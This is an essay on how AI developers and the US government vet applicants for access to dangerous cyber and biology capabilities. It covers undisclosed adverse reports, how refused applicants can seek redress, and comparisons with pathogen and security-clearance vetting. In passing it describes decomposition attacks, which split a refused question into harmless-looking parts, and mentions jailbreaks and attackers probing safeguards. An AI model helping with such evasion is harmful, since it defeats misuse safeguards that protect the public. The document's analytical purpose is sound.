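# Using confidential adverse information to decide who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities

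## Background: why access is vetted and what is kept secret

Developers of advanced AI models withhold some capabilities from the general public and offer them to people they have vetted. An *access scheme* gives approved applicants either a model the public cannot use or a version of a public model that refuses fewer requests. These schemes mainly cover cybersecurity and biology, which have many *dual-use capabilities*, such as finding software flaws or designing proteins, that can be used for both protection and attack. This vetting comes from banking, where staff establish who customers are and what they intend before serving them, and is still called *know-your-customer* (KYC).

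The *adjudicator*, the person or body that decides on an application, works mostly from what the applicant submits, but sometimes a former employer writes in or another AI company passes on a warning. Anything that counts against an applicant is *adverse information*, whether it is a court record or an unsupported claim. If the adjudicator uses it without showing it to the applicant, it is an *undisclosed report*. The adjudicator can err by turning away someone who would never have misused the model (a *false refusal*) or by admitting someone who goes on to misuse it (a *false approval*). Agencies that grant security clearances or keep watchlists have faced both errors for decades. AI developers have begun to face them recently because of the kind of requests people send to their models.

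### Why the words of a request are not enough

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it, and the wording doesn't show which of them is asking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives older examples of the same problem from medicine. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and anyone who makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against.

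In cybersecurity the overlap is at least as large. A penetration tester, whom a system's owner hires to attack it and find its weak points, may type the same commands as a criminal hacker. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, therefore treats a dual-use activity as abuse under its rules when the user means harm or lacks proper authorisation. The request itself shows neither intent nor authorisation, so the user can only assert them, and users lie. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who posed as an American defence manufacturer while, in the company's assessment, working with a Chinese one. Another user was buying goods for Russian defence customers, and each of his requests, such as a price enquiry or a tender document, looked mundane on its own. Wybitul discusses a deliberate version of this, the *decomposition attack*, in which an adversary breaks a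 question that the model would refuse into a series of ordinary ones that it will answer.

Even a developer that reads whole conversations may not be able to tell whether a user means harm. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 biology research efforts with worrying features, but it could not be certain that the people behind them meant harm, the Californian television station KEYT reported. The company shut the work down anyway, according to Volz's New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

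### Refusing everyone, or asking who they are

A developer that cannot tell dangerous users from harmless ones can refuse all questions on a topic. Anthropic nearly did this when it launched Claude Fable 5. It sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, knowing that most of the people affected would be harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic cut these diversions by about 85 per cent, which helped patients, students and clinicians. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for their research. Security workers have had a milder version of this problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), some of OpenAI's partners complained that earlier models sometimes refused their dual-use questions.

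Removing the dangerous ability from the model would be cleaner, but Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, report that nobody has yet done this well and warn that it may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers stop refusing by topic and instead judge each request on several dimensions of how much it would help attackers and defenders. That should spare many harmless users a refusal, but it does little for the antibody question, where the content is the same whoever asks.

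Wybitul proposes that the developer ask users to prove who they are only when the answer is sensitive. Specialists first help the developer sort knowledge into categories by risk and set a check for each. In the paper's sketch for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for CRISPR gene editing require an identity document, and information on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. While the model writes its answer, an automated classifier checks it for restricted material. If the user lacks the required credential, the system refuses and names the one needed. In doubtful cases, it can log the exchange more closely and hold the answer for a safety review.

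The argument for such checks is strong for requests that models already refuse. Legitimate users are no worse off, since they can either accept the refusal as before or prove who they are and get an answer. Safety does not suffer so long as the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. The argument is harder to make for questions that models answer freely today. To stop decomposition attacks, the developer has to put some of these questions behind a check as well, which burdens honest users. Wybitul tries to set an upper bound on this burden for pathogen biology. Conversations on topics that matched a list of biology keywords made up 0.85 per cent of a set of one million anonymised Claude conversations, so even a crude system that required verification for all of them would affect fewer than one query in a hundred. For comparison, one existing set of safety classifiers wrongly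 refuses about 0.5 per cent of queries.

The figure averages over all users, most of whom would never run into the check, so it understates the burden on someone like a virologist, who would run into it all day. The conversations also came from Claude's free and Pro plans, and most professional biology may happen elsewhere.

Developers have adopted the general idea. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) is based on the claim that risk depends on the model, the user and the signals of trust around the user. The company promises "clear, objective criteria" so that it does not decide arbitrarily who gets access. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) add in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a banned anonymous user can return in minutes under a new account, whereas a banned verified user has to pass the identity check again.

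Wybitul admits two objections. The checks tie real names to requests, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Wybitul proposes a clear privacy policy and logging tools that protect privacy. Developers can also have an outside firm hold the most sensitive documents. Anthropic, for example, leaves passport images and selfies with Persona and looks at them when it needs to, such as when reviewing an appeal. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, because the scheme works only if somebody can connect the name to the request.

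The other objection is that vetting can exclude competent researchers. Some countries do not issue the certificates that a scheme might demand, so researchers there cannot provide them. People without an institution are in a similar position. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for which biology questions models should refuse, recommends opening part of the restricted material to verified scientists "with institutional oversight", and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Wybitul suggests that developers approve such people manually for now. That seems right, but it brings back the case-by-case human judgement that standard credentials had made unnecessary.

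Credentials also have a limit that the paper does not dwell on, which is that they are good evidence of identity and training but weak evidence of intent. OpenAI concedes on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that asking for identification and a professional purpose will not prevent all misuse. Wybitul's framework sets tighter limits on users who break the rules repeatedly, but otherwise makes no provision for adverse information about someone whose credentials are in order. Developers are likely to receive such information. Anthropic already shares what it learns about misuse with authorities and other companies. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments and AI companies to share information about employees whom developers have dismissed as high security risks. Their proposal is meant for hiring, but a developer that holds this information would find it hard to ignore if one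 of those former employees applied as a customer.

### What can be kept secret

Four things can be hidden from an applicant: the criteria for the decision, the existence of a report about him, the content of that report, and its source. All four are easily lumped together as "confidential", but the reasons for hiding them differ, and so does the harm that hiding them causes.

Developers hide their criteria so that applicants can't prepare to meet them. Anthropic finds that sophisticated attackers probe its safeguards continuously, and one extortionist in its files claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the firms he had broken into. If a developer announced that two paid bounties earn access, he could pass. But secrecy also leaves honest applicants guessing what would count as proof, and unable to tell whether a decision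 follows a rule or is arbitrary. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for methods of detection than for grounds of refusal. A developer can say that it refuses people who sell exploits to criminals without helping them evade the rule, but if it names the online markets its staff watch, those sellers can trade elsewhere.

The best reason for hiding the *existence* of a report is to protect a live investigation. Someone who learns that the police or a security team has a file on him can delete evidence, warn his partners and open accounts under other names. But hiding its existence is also the kind of secrecy that harms an innocent applicant most, because he does not know there is anything to answer. He therefore has no particular reason to seek *redress*, a procedure for having the decision reviewed and the record corrected. If the report is about another man of the same name, the one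 person certain to spot the mistake never hears of it.

In other cases the applicant may learn that a report exists but not what is in it. Details can expose a detection method. If an applicant learns that two of his accounts shared a server on a certain night, he knows how the developer connected them. Details can also identify a source, for example when only two people were in the room. Without them, however, the applicant cannot answer specific allegations. He can deny wrongdoing, but a guilty applicant can do the same, and he cannot produce the contract or travel record that would disprove a specific charge. A *gist*, a summary of the allegations that is specific enough to answer but written to protect the source, restores part of his ability to respond.

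The adjudicator may also keep the informant's name secret. People who report a colleague may fear a lawsuit, the loss of work in a small trade, or worse, and fewer of them will probably come forward if the adjudicator cannot promise confidentiality. But an applicant who doesn't know the informant's name cannot explain why that person might be mistaken or lying. For example, the two may have quarreled over money, or the informant may have left the firm before the events he describes. If the source is confidential, meaning that the adjudicator knows the name but withholds it, the adjudicator can investigate these possibilities. This is far harder if the source is anonymous even to the adjudicator.

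A developer doesn't have to hide all of this. It can publish its criteria, admit that it holds a report, give the gist and still protect the informant. Hiding the report's existence also hides its content and source, so it is a drastic step if the only worry is retaliation. Some reasons for secrecy also last longer than others. Investigations close and detection methods go out of use, but an informant may have to spend the rest of their career in the same small field as the person they reported.

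### Refusals that look alike

An applicant can be refused without any adverse report. In an identity failure, the developer cannot match the applicant to his documents, perhaps because the photograph is blurred or the developer's own software is at fault. OpenAI once removed access from some users of its cyber scheme after a technical error in its verification process, and told them to apply again. In a weak application, the applicant's identity is sound but the evidence of his professional work is thin, for example because a link is dead or a certificate is in the wrong name. On the page for its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic tells unsuccessful applicants that they can try again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. An applicant refused because of an adverse report has no such remedy, because his identity and evidence are already sound and better paperwork would not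 answer the allegation against him.

An applicant may not be able to tell which of these has happened to him. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one user described passing the identity check and then getting a message that covered both an unverified identity and an ineligible account. Support staff could not say what was wrong, and they cannot give details of the checks behind any result. The user suspected a bug, and that may well be the explanation, but someone with a damning report on file could have received the same message. A user with a blurred photograph can eventually fix the problem by trial and error, but only an adverse report raises the question of whether, and how, to judge a person on evidence he has not seen.

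### An invented case

Suppose an independent security researcher with no employer to vouch for him applies for a cyber tier, a level of access at which the model refuses less security work. Real schemes accept such people, though Anthropic, for example, admits individuals only to the lowest of its three cyber tiers. His identity checks out, and the developer would approve him if it had only his application to consider.

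The developer also holds one confidential report. In it, a former colleague, whose name the developer knows, alleges that the researcher sold a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) to an unknown buyer. There is no second witness, no police record and no sign of misuse on the researcher's existing account. The researcher does not know the report exists.

The colleague has left out important details. Governments and security firms buy exploits, as do criminals, so selling one is not always wrong. "Unknown" could mean that the researcher never learned who his buyer was, which would be reckless at best, or merely that the colleague never did. The colleague has not said whether he saw the sale, heard the researcher talk about it, or worked it out from something else. He may bear a grudge, but he may also be the only person who knows, and have taken a real risk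 in coming forward. Few people worked with the researcher at the time, so revealing even the date of the alleged sale might identify the colleague.

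## How today's AI access schemes decide and what they tell applicants

The independent researcher in the invented case could apply to two cyber schemes today, OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Both companies explain at length how to apply, but say much less about how they decide and very little about what applicants can do after a refusal.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started the scheme in February 2026 under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of honest work, and it decided to relax them for verified users. It introduced two tiers in August 2026, The Stack reported in *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*.

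Daybreak Blue is for defenders. Its members get models that refuse fewer requests for tasks such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works, but OpenAI keeps its ordinary safeguards on the newest models they use, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Daybreak Red is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission. It also relaxes the safeguards on the newest models and adds specialised cyber models that Blue members cannot use. The latest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires additional approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access "as an exception" but offers no way to request an exception.

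To apply for Blue, an individual needs a paid account with extra login protection and a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is signing in. OpenAI lets him start the identity check only once he has these. These conditions make it hard for a thief to take over an approved account, but they don't stop an account holder who intends harm, since he can buy a security key too.

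OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. The organisation fills in an intake form, and the identity-checking firm Persona emails the organisation's contact to verify the business. OpenAI then carries out what it calls "internal eligibility and suitability checks" and tells the organisation which tier it qualifies for. The applicant can follow every step except the internal checks, where any adverse report would matter. OpenAI doesn't explain what the checks consist of or what would make an organisation unsuitable.

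OpenAI lists some factors it weighs for all applicants: identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. These fall well short of the "clear, objective criteria" that OpenAI has promised. The minimum age of 18 and the security key requirement are clear and objective, but meeting such conditions doesn't guarantee approval. "Risk considerations" could cover almost anything. The ability to strengthen the ecosystem is unrelated to danger, so OpenAI could turn down a harmless applicant because he would contribute little. He might then conclude that the company thinks he is a criminal.

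OpenAI sets no target for how long a decision should take. Membership does not change how long the company keeps a customer's data, so an organisation that wants OpenAI to retain nothing has to arrange that separately.

OpenAI's rules on losing access are clearest for the most innocent case, in which a member loses approval after switching off the login protection or no longer having a qualifying key. OpenAI tells them in a notice which requirement changed. They can then fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply, but they aren't guaranteed to get back in. If the notice concerns "a different eligibility or policy decision", OpenAI tells members only to follow the instructions in it, and doesn't say whether it would include reasons.

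### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic reorganised its programme in October 2026. It now has three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and is the only tier open to individuals.
- **Red Team Access** lets organisations do authorised penetration testing and develop exploits, with up to 75 users.
- **Specialized Access**, for up to 25 users per organisation, covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, again with authorisation.

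Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, among them extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent.

Individuals who want Defense Access show a government identity document, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their security work. Red Team applicants need evidence that outsiders can check. A testing firm can offer, for example, an industry accreditation or a recent credit in its own name for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm that has neither must show that it registered as a business at least a year ago, advertises its testing services publicly and employs at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Companies with an in-house red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses) must confirm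 that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

These lists are much closer to real criteria than anything OpenAI publishes for Daybreak. A firm can judge before applying whether it has roughly the right evidence, and if Anthropic refuses it, the firm can at least rule out some explanations. But Anthropic warns that meeting a list's requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and it doesn't say what else counts. The lists are least helpful to people like the independent researcher, because he knows he must describe his work but not what would make the description good enough.

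Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each application in depth with the US government. Two days is enough time to check a passport but probably not to investigate an allegation like the one against the researcher, so an adjudicator who held such a report would have to miss the target, ignore the report or act on it without checking it.

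Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The default period for its Mythos models, the least restricted it offers, is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some organisations have an exemption, which they can keep for internal work. Retention gives the company first-hand evidence of what members do with the model, which is usually better than a third party's account of what they did elsewhere. But it only helps once they have used the model for a while.

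Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees the member breaking its policies. Read literally, this ties withdrawal to conduct the company has seen itself. "Sole discretion" means the company alone judges what it has seen.

Neither company tells cyber applicants whether a person or software makes the final decision, or whether anyone checks a refusal before it goes out.

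### What a refused applicant gets

In August 2026 OpenAI told applicants that Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals", and that its support staff could not change or explain a result. By November OpenAI had dropped the sentence about retries and appeals, but it still doesn't describe an appeal process. A refused applicant can now try again if the verification system offers another attempt. Support staff still cannot override the decision or "provide details about the checks behind the result".

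The system's errors make this harder to defend. Blue members who lost access through a technical error by OpenAI had to reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee of getting back in. One of them, a member for more than a month, wrote in the company forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that they had reapplied as instructed and got a message saying that either the identity check had failed or the account was ineligible. Support staff confirmed that they could not restore the earlier result. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reported losing access without explanation a day after the welcome email.

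In the support forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the applicant kept seeing an instruction to retry, while support staff insisted that the scheme didn't allow retries. A teammate had got in after several attempts on different devices. Threads like this show what it is like to be refused when the only staff you can reach can't change the result. They don't show how often OpenAI makes mistakes, because people post on a support forum when something has gone wrong.

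Anthropic treats refused applicants somewhat better. They keep any lower tier they qualify for and can reapply after seven days. They can also download a copy of their submission to help them work out what was missing, and Anthropic advises them to check that they used the right account and type of verification. All of this assumes that the fault lay in the application. In its guidance for the programme, Anthropic says nothing about giving reasons or hearing appeals.

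Anthropic hears appeals from people whose accounts it has banned. *Identity verification on Claude* directs them to a form, and the company's Safeguards team investigates. Anthropic has no published appeal process for people it has refused a cyber tier. The difference makes some sense, since a ban takes away access the user already had, while a refused applicant can still use the public models. But for a professional tester whose competitors are all in the scheme, a refusal could easily cost more than a ban.

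Reapplying is a poor substitute for an appeal because it leads the developer to consider new evidence rather than re-examine its own reasoning. If a developer had refused the researcher because of his former colleague's allegation, a second application could even hurt him, since better evidence that he is good at writing exploits might make the allegation look more plausible.

### The life-sciences schemes

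OpenAI has several access routes for biologists. The most basic, Trusted Access for Biology Research, lets organisations use its ordinary models for legitimate biological work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer must also confirm that it has safeguards against misconduct by its own staff, including reporting channels and a named person who watches for insider threats.

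OpenAI has a separate access scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-sciences research. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while the Research tier adds the more capable models and requires a further review. OpenAI's *Request access* gives three principles for admission: research with a clear public benefit, strong governance, and tight control over who inside the applicant's organisation can use the model. A member of OpenAI's team reviews each submission. Laboratories at American universities can apply through an academic plan.

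These criteria concern institutions far more than individuals. This makes sense in biology, where most dangerous work needs a laboratory and a laboratory usually has people responsible for safety. An institution can also vouch for its staff, which provides assurance that a passport does not. But OpenAI therefore learns about individual scientists mainly through their employers, and a scientist without an employer has no obvious way to get access.

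OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* tells anyone who wants to question a decision about GPT-Rosalind to follow the instructions in the decision notice, then contact support if the next step is unclear. This is slightly more than Daybreak applicants get, because OpenAI recognises that people may want to ask about a decision. But it doesn't promise reasons or a second reviewer.

OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Biology Research also give it broader powers to withdraw access than Anthropic claims in its cyber programme. OpenAI may take any action it thinks necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or its business, including suspending a customer without a refund. It doesn't have to find a violation first, so on the wording alone it could act on a suspicion or a report from someone else.

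Less is public about Anthropic's scheme. On its Mythos 5.2 page, the company directs researchers to a Life Sciences Verification Program but gives no criteria. In an earlier announcement about free subscriptions for scientists, Anthropic said it was setting up an access programme for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. It did not say which partner would make the final decision on applicants.

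### When the government chooses the users

Besides advising companies on their schemes, the US government has intervened directly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, the order followed a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended the models for all customers because it could not easily comply in any other way.

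The American non-profit Protect Democracy gives more detail in its *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over government secrecy about AI. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model. When Mythos 5 came back, it was at first available only to organisations that government agencies had designated as "trusted partners". The agencies did not publish the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June.

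The original order was a crude form of vetting that excluded people for their nationality, so there was no allegation for anyone to answer and no individual assessment to get wrong. The later choice of trusted partners did involve judgements about particular organisations, but nobody outside could examine those judgements.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. Protect Democracy alleges that in late June the company privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to government-vetted partners. The group makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that a plaintiff has reason to think something is true but cannot yet prove it.

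By then, under an executive order of 2 June, agencies were working on a standing, voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer asks the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government can have exclusive access for up to 30 days, and selected trusted partners can then have early access. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order made the test for covered models classified, but not the framework. The White House finished the framework by the start of August and chose not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know who the trusted partners were.

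Protect Democracy requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. The group said it wanted the text of the framework, the names of the participants, and the government's process for granting or withholding access, but not the classified test. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had also asked the White House to release the framework.

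The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of documents that came with the refusal. One is the seven-page framework itself. Another 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, dated from 25 June to 17 September. They name the trusted partners the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes.

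So federal officials saw customers' names and told the developers which ones they had cleared. The list of documents doesn't show how the officials decided, whether they turned anyone down, or whether any customer learned that its name was under review. Protect Democracy had not asked for records of refusals, so their absence from the list doesn't show whether the officials refused anyone.

The government's reasons for secrecy are stronger for the customers' names than for the framework's rules. Companies have a fair interest in keeping their customer lists from competitors, and the government cites the exemption for confidential business information to protect the 28 messages. It doesn't cite that exemption for the framework, where it relies partly on the national security exemption. That exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August a White House official described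 the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by early November.

For an organisation that hopes to become a trusted partner, the federal arrangement is worse than either company's own scheme. An unsuccessful applicant to Daybreak at least knows that OpenAI rejected the application. As Protect Democracy argues, a company outside the federal arrangement can't know why it is outside or what it is missing. Independent and open-source developers appear to have no way to apply.

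### Tiers without accountability

RUSI accepts in its article that there are good reasons to give some users more access than others. It objects that companies and governments do this without making clear who decides, what the criteria are, or how someone given less access can challenge the result. It contrasts the American framework with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets the EU's AI Office demand access to models, but under powers that anyone can read in the statute.

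RUSI published this criticism soon after the June order. Anthropic's evidence lists from October have since partly met the demand for published criteria, at least for professional testing firms, but neither company has done much about the demand for a way to challenge decisions. RUSI's argument still applies in full to the federal framework.

The lack of a way to challenge decisions matters more as access becomes commercially valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for an early Mythos model. RUSI adds that being named a trusted partner may be worth money. If being in a scheme helps a company win business, the people who decide on applications also affect who wins it, so they have more reason than an ordinary security team to show that they follow rules.

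RUSI wants all developers to share a standard. That could help applicants, who now have to prove the same things to each company in different ways. RUSI's own argument is mainly about developers, which have little room to refuse the government's demands when they negotiate alone, but would have some political support if they could point to an agreed standard. The standard would have to cover what developers tell the applicants they refuse, as well as the evidence they ask for, or refused applicants could still be told nothing.

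### What the companies do not say about negative reports

In their published terms and guidance for these schemes, OpenAI and Anthropic do not say whether they accept negative reports about applicants from third parties, or whether they would tell an applicant about such a report. They also do not say whether warnings that developers share with one another affect access decisions.

Some of the companies' wording is broad enough to include such reports. "Suitability checks" and "risk considerations" could refer to an informant's letter, but they could just as well refer to a sanctions list or the applicant's past use of the company's models. These phrases don't show whether either company uses undisclosed reports.

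When the companies mention checks on people's conduct, they mostly leave them to the customer. Anthropic requires organisations in its two higher cyber tiers to attest that they have background checks in place. As the rules are worded, the employer runs the checks and Anthropic receives the attestation, so Anthropic might not learn of anything damaging the checks find about an employee.

OpenAI's biology terms come closest to requiring customers to report a person. A customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any misuse of its access and any actual or suspected unauthorised access. A laboratory might therefore have to report one of its own scientists before establishing what happened. The terms don't specify whether OpenAI would record the scientist's name, whether anyone would tell the scientist about the report, or whether the report would count against a later application from another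 institution.

This lack of information causes trouble for informants as well as applicants. If the researcher's former colleague wanted to warn a developer, he could not learn from the schemes' rules where to write, what evidence would be useful, or whether the developer would keep his name confidential. He might give up or send a vague accusation to a general support address. Either way, the adjudicator would be worse informed than if the developer had published a procedure.

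The table compares the schemes on the terms that were public in November 2026.

| Scheme | Criteria published | Reasons given for refusal | Appeal | Government role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak (OpenAI) | Entry conditions and broad factors | Support staff cannot give details | None described; another attempt if the system offers one | None stated |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Detailed evidence lists for Red Team Access; less for the other tiers | None promised | None described; applicants can reapply after seven days | Reviews Specialized Access applications with Anthropic |
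| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | General requirements | None promised | None described | None stated |
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Three broad principles | None promised; applicants receive a decision notice | None described; applicants can put questions to support | None stated |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | None on the Mythos 5.2 page | Not stated | Not stated | Partner in setting up access for life scientists |
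| Federal trusted partners | None; the government withholds the framework | Not public | Not public | Clears the partners |

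## Setting the grounds for refusal before any report is read

A ground for refusal as loose as OpenAI's "risk considerations" allows an adjudicator to consider reports of unpaid debts, heavy drinking or a quarrel with a former client. If the ground were instead that the applicant had broken into a computer system without permission, those reports would be irrelevant, and the adjudicator would not need to find out whether they were true.

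Grounds fixed in advance therefore limit how a secret report can affect the decision. Before deciding whether to believe an allegation, the adjudicator assumes it is entirely true and asks whether it would meet one of the stated grounds. If it wouldn't, he sets it aside. This most protects applicants who can't see the report, because they can't object that it is irrelevant.

It also matters when the grounds for refusal are written. An adjudicator who has just read that an applicant cheated his business partner will probably think worse of him, and it is easy to come up with a security reason for refusing someone you already distrust. It is harder if the reason has to come from a list written before the report arrived.

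A list of grounds for refusal can keep out irrelevant reports but not false ones, and an informant who has read the list can invent a report that fits it. The list may also omit a real danger that its drafters did not foresee. Governments that vet people for sensitive work differ widely in how much they write down and how much they leave to judgement.

### Checking pathogen workers against a list

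In the United States, anyone who wants to work with anthrax bacteria, ricin or other listed pathogens and toxins needs approval from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run jointly. At the end of 2024, the program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with approved access.

Each of those people has passed a *security risk assessment*, which is an electronic records check rather than a judgement about the person. The applicant posts a completed form and two fingerprint cards to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group, which searches for anything that would make him a "restricted person". According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the FBI identifies the people whom the law bars, and the programme then grants or refuses access.

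The federal criminal code defines a restricted person as someone who:

- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or has a conviction for one;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- unlawfully uses a controlled drug;
- is in the United States unlawfully;
- has a formal finding of serious mental incapacity against them, or a past commitment to a mental institution;
- is a national of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident, or acts for such a country's government;
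- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces; or
- belongs to a terrorist organisation or acts for one.

Most of these are facts that a court, an army or an immigration office has already recorded, so the FBI rarely has to judge the applicant's character. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General inspected the assessment in its early years and found that the programme provided a clear standard for access.

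The programme refuses few people. In 2024 it granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI identified 18 restricted persons, or about one for every 234 approvals. The refusal rate per person is a little higher, because the approvals include renewals and people approved at more than one organisation. The most common reason was being in the country unlawfully, which applied to seven of the 18. The list can also exclude people without a formal refusal, because those who can see that they fall into a category have no reason to apply, and laboratories have no reason to put them forward.

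A secret report has little influence on a check of this kind. If a colleague writes that a microbiologist has become bitter and talks about revenge, the report matches nothing on the list, even if it is true. This is the main weakness of relying on records, because a dangerous person may have no record. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001, worked with approved access for years. The programme now also requires laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to assess their own staff's suitability, which brings back the judgement that using a list avoids.

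The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 also requires the FBI to look for people whom a federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency "reasonably suspects" of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent criminal organisation, or of being an agent of a foreign power. The programme must refuse a restricted person, but it can choose whether to refuse a suspect. Because a suspicion can come from an informant, an undisclosed report can affect this decision, but the statute limits what the report can be about. A claim that the microbiologist works for a foreign intelligence service raises a ground for refusal, but a claim that he is arrogant and careless with money does not.

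A refused applicant has 180 days to appeal in writing to the department that refused him, and must state the facts he relies on. This is a reasonable remedy for someone the FBI has confused with a convicted man of the same name, since he can produce fingerprints and court records. It is much weaker for a suspect, because the department may consider evidence without showing it to him.

The programme similarly judges confidential complaints about laboratories against public regulations. The inspectors general of the two departments run confidential channels through which anyone can report a safety or security problem with the listed agents. They then ask the programme to determine whether anyone broke the regulations. The agriculture department's inspector general received one such report in 2024.

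### Judging the whole person

Applicants for American security clearances face a much broader inquiry. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which applies the same criteria to everyone who needs access to classified information or a sensitive government post. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

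The government used to have more than one set of guidelines. According to ClearanceJobs (2017), a trade publication, the rules for the most closely held intelligence had a guideline on foreign preference that differed greatly from the one in the general rules of 2005. In principle, an applicant with two passports could have been acceptable under one and not the other. Officials studied the guidelines for eight years before the Director of National Intelligence signed a common version on 10 December 2016. According to Compass Rose Legal Group's *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)*, it took effect on 8 June 2017. The Department of Energy (DOE) copied it into its own regulations that December.

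The directive still appears to be in force. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center names this version in its *Policy Guidance*, an official list that is now archived. RAND, an American research institute, advises prospective applicants to read the directive in full.

An adjudicator who applies SEAD 4 starts with the guideline that covers the adverse information. Each guideline lists disqualifying conditions, which raise a concern, and mitigating conditions, which can remove it. Under the guideline on information technology, for example, entering a system without authorisation is a disqualifying condition. The applicant can mitigate it by showing that it happened long ago and is unlikely to recur, that it was minor and he did it only to get his organisation's work done, that it was an accident which he promptly reported and tried to correct, or that his training or instructions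 were inadequate.

The adjudicator then considers the applicant's life as a whole, favourable information as well as unfavourable. The directive lists nine factors to consider, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was, why he did it, whether he has changed since, whether somebody could use the conduct to blackmail him, and how likely he is to do it again. If any doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it in favour of national security by refusing the clearance.

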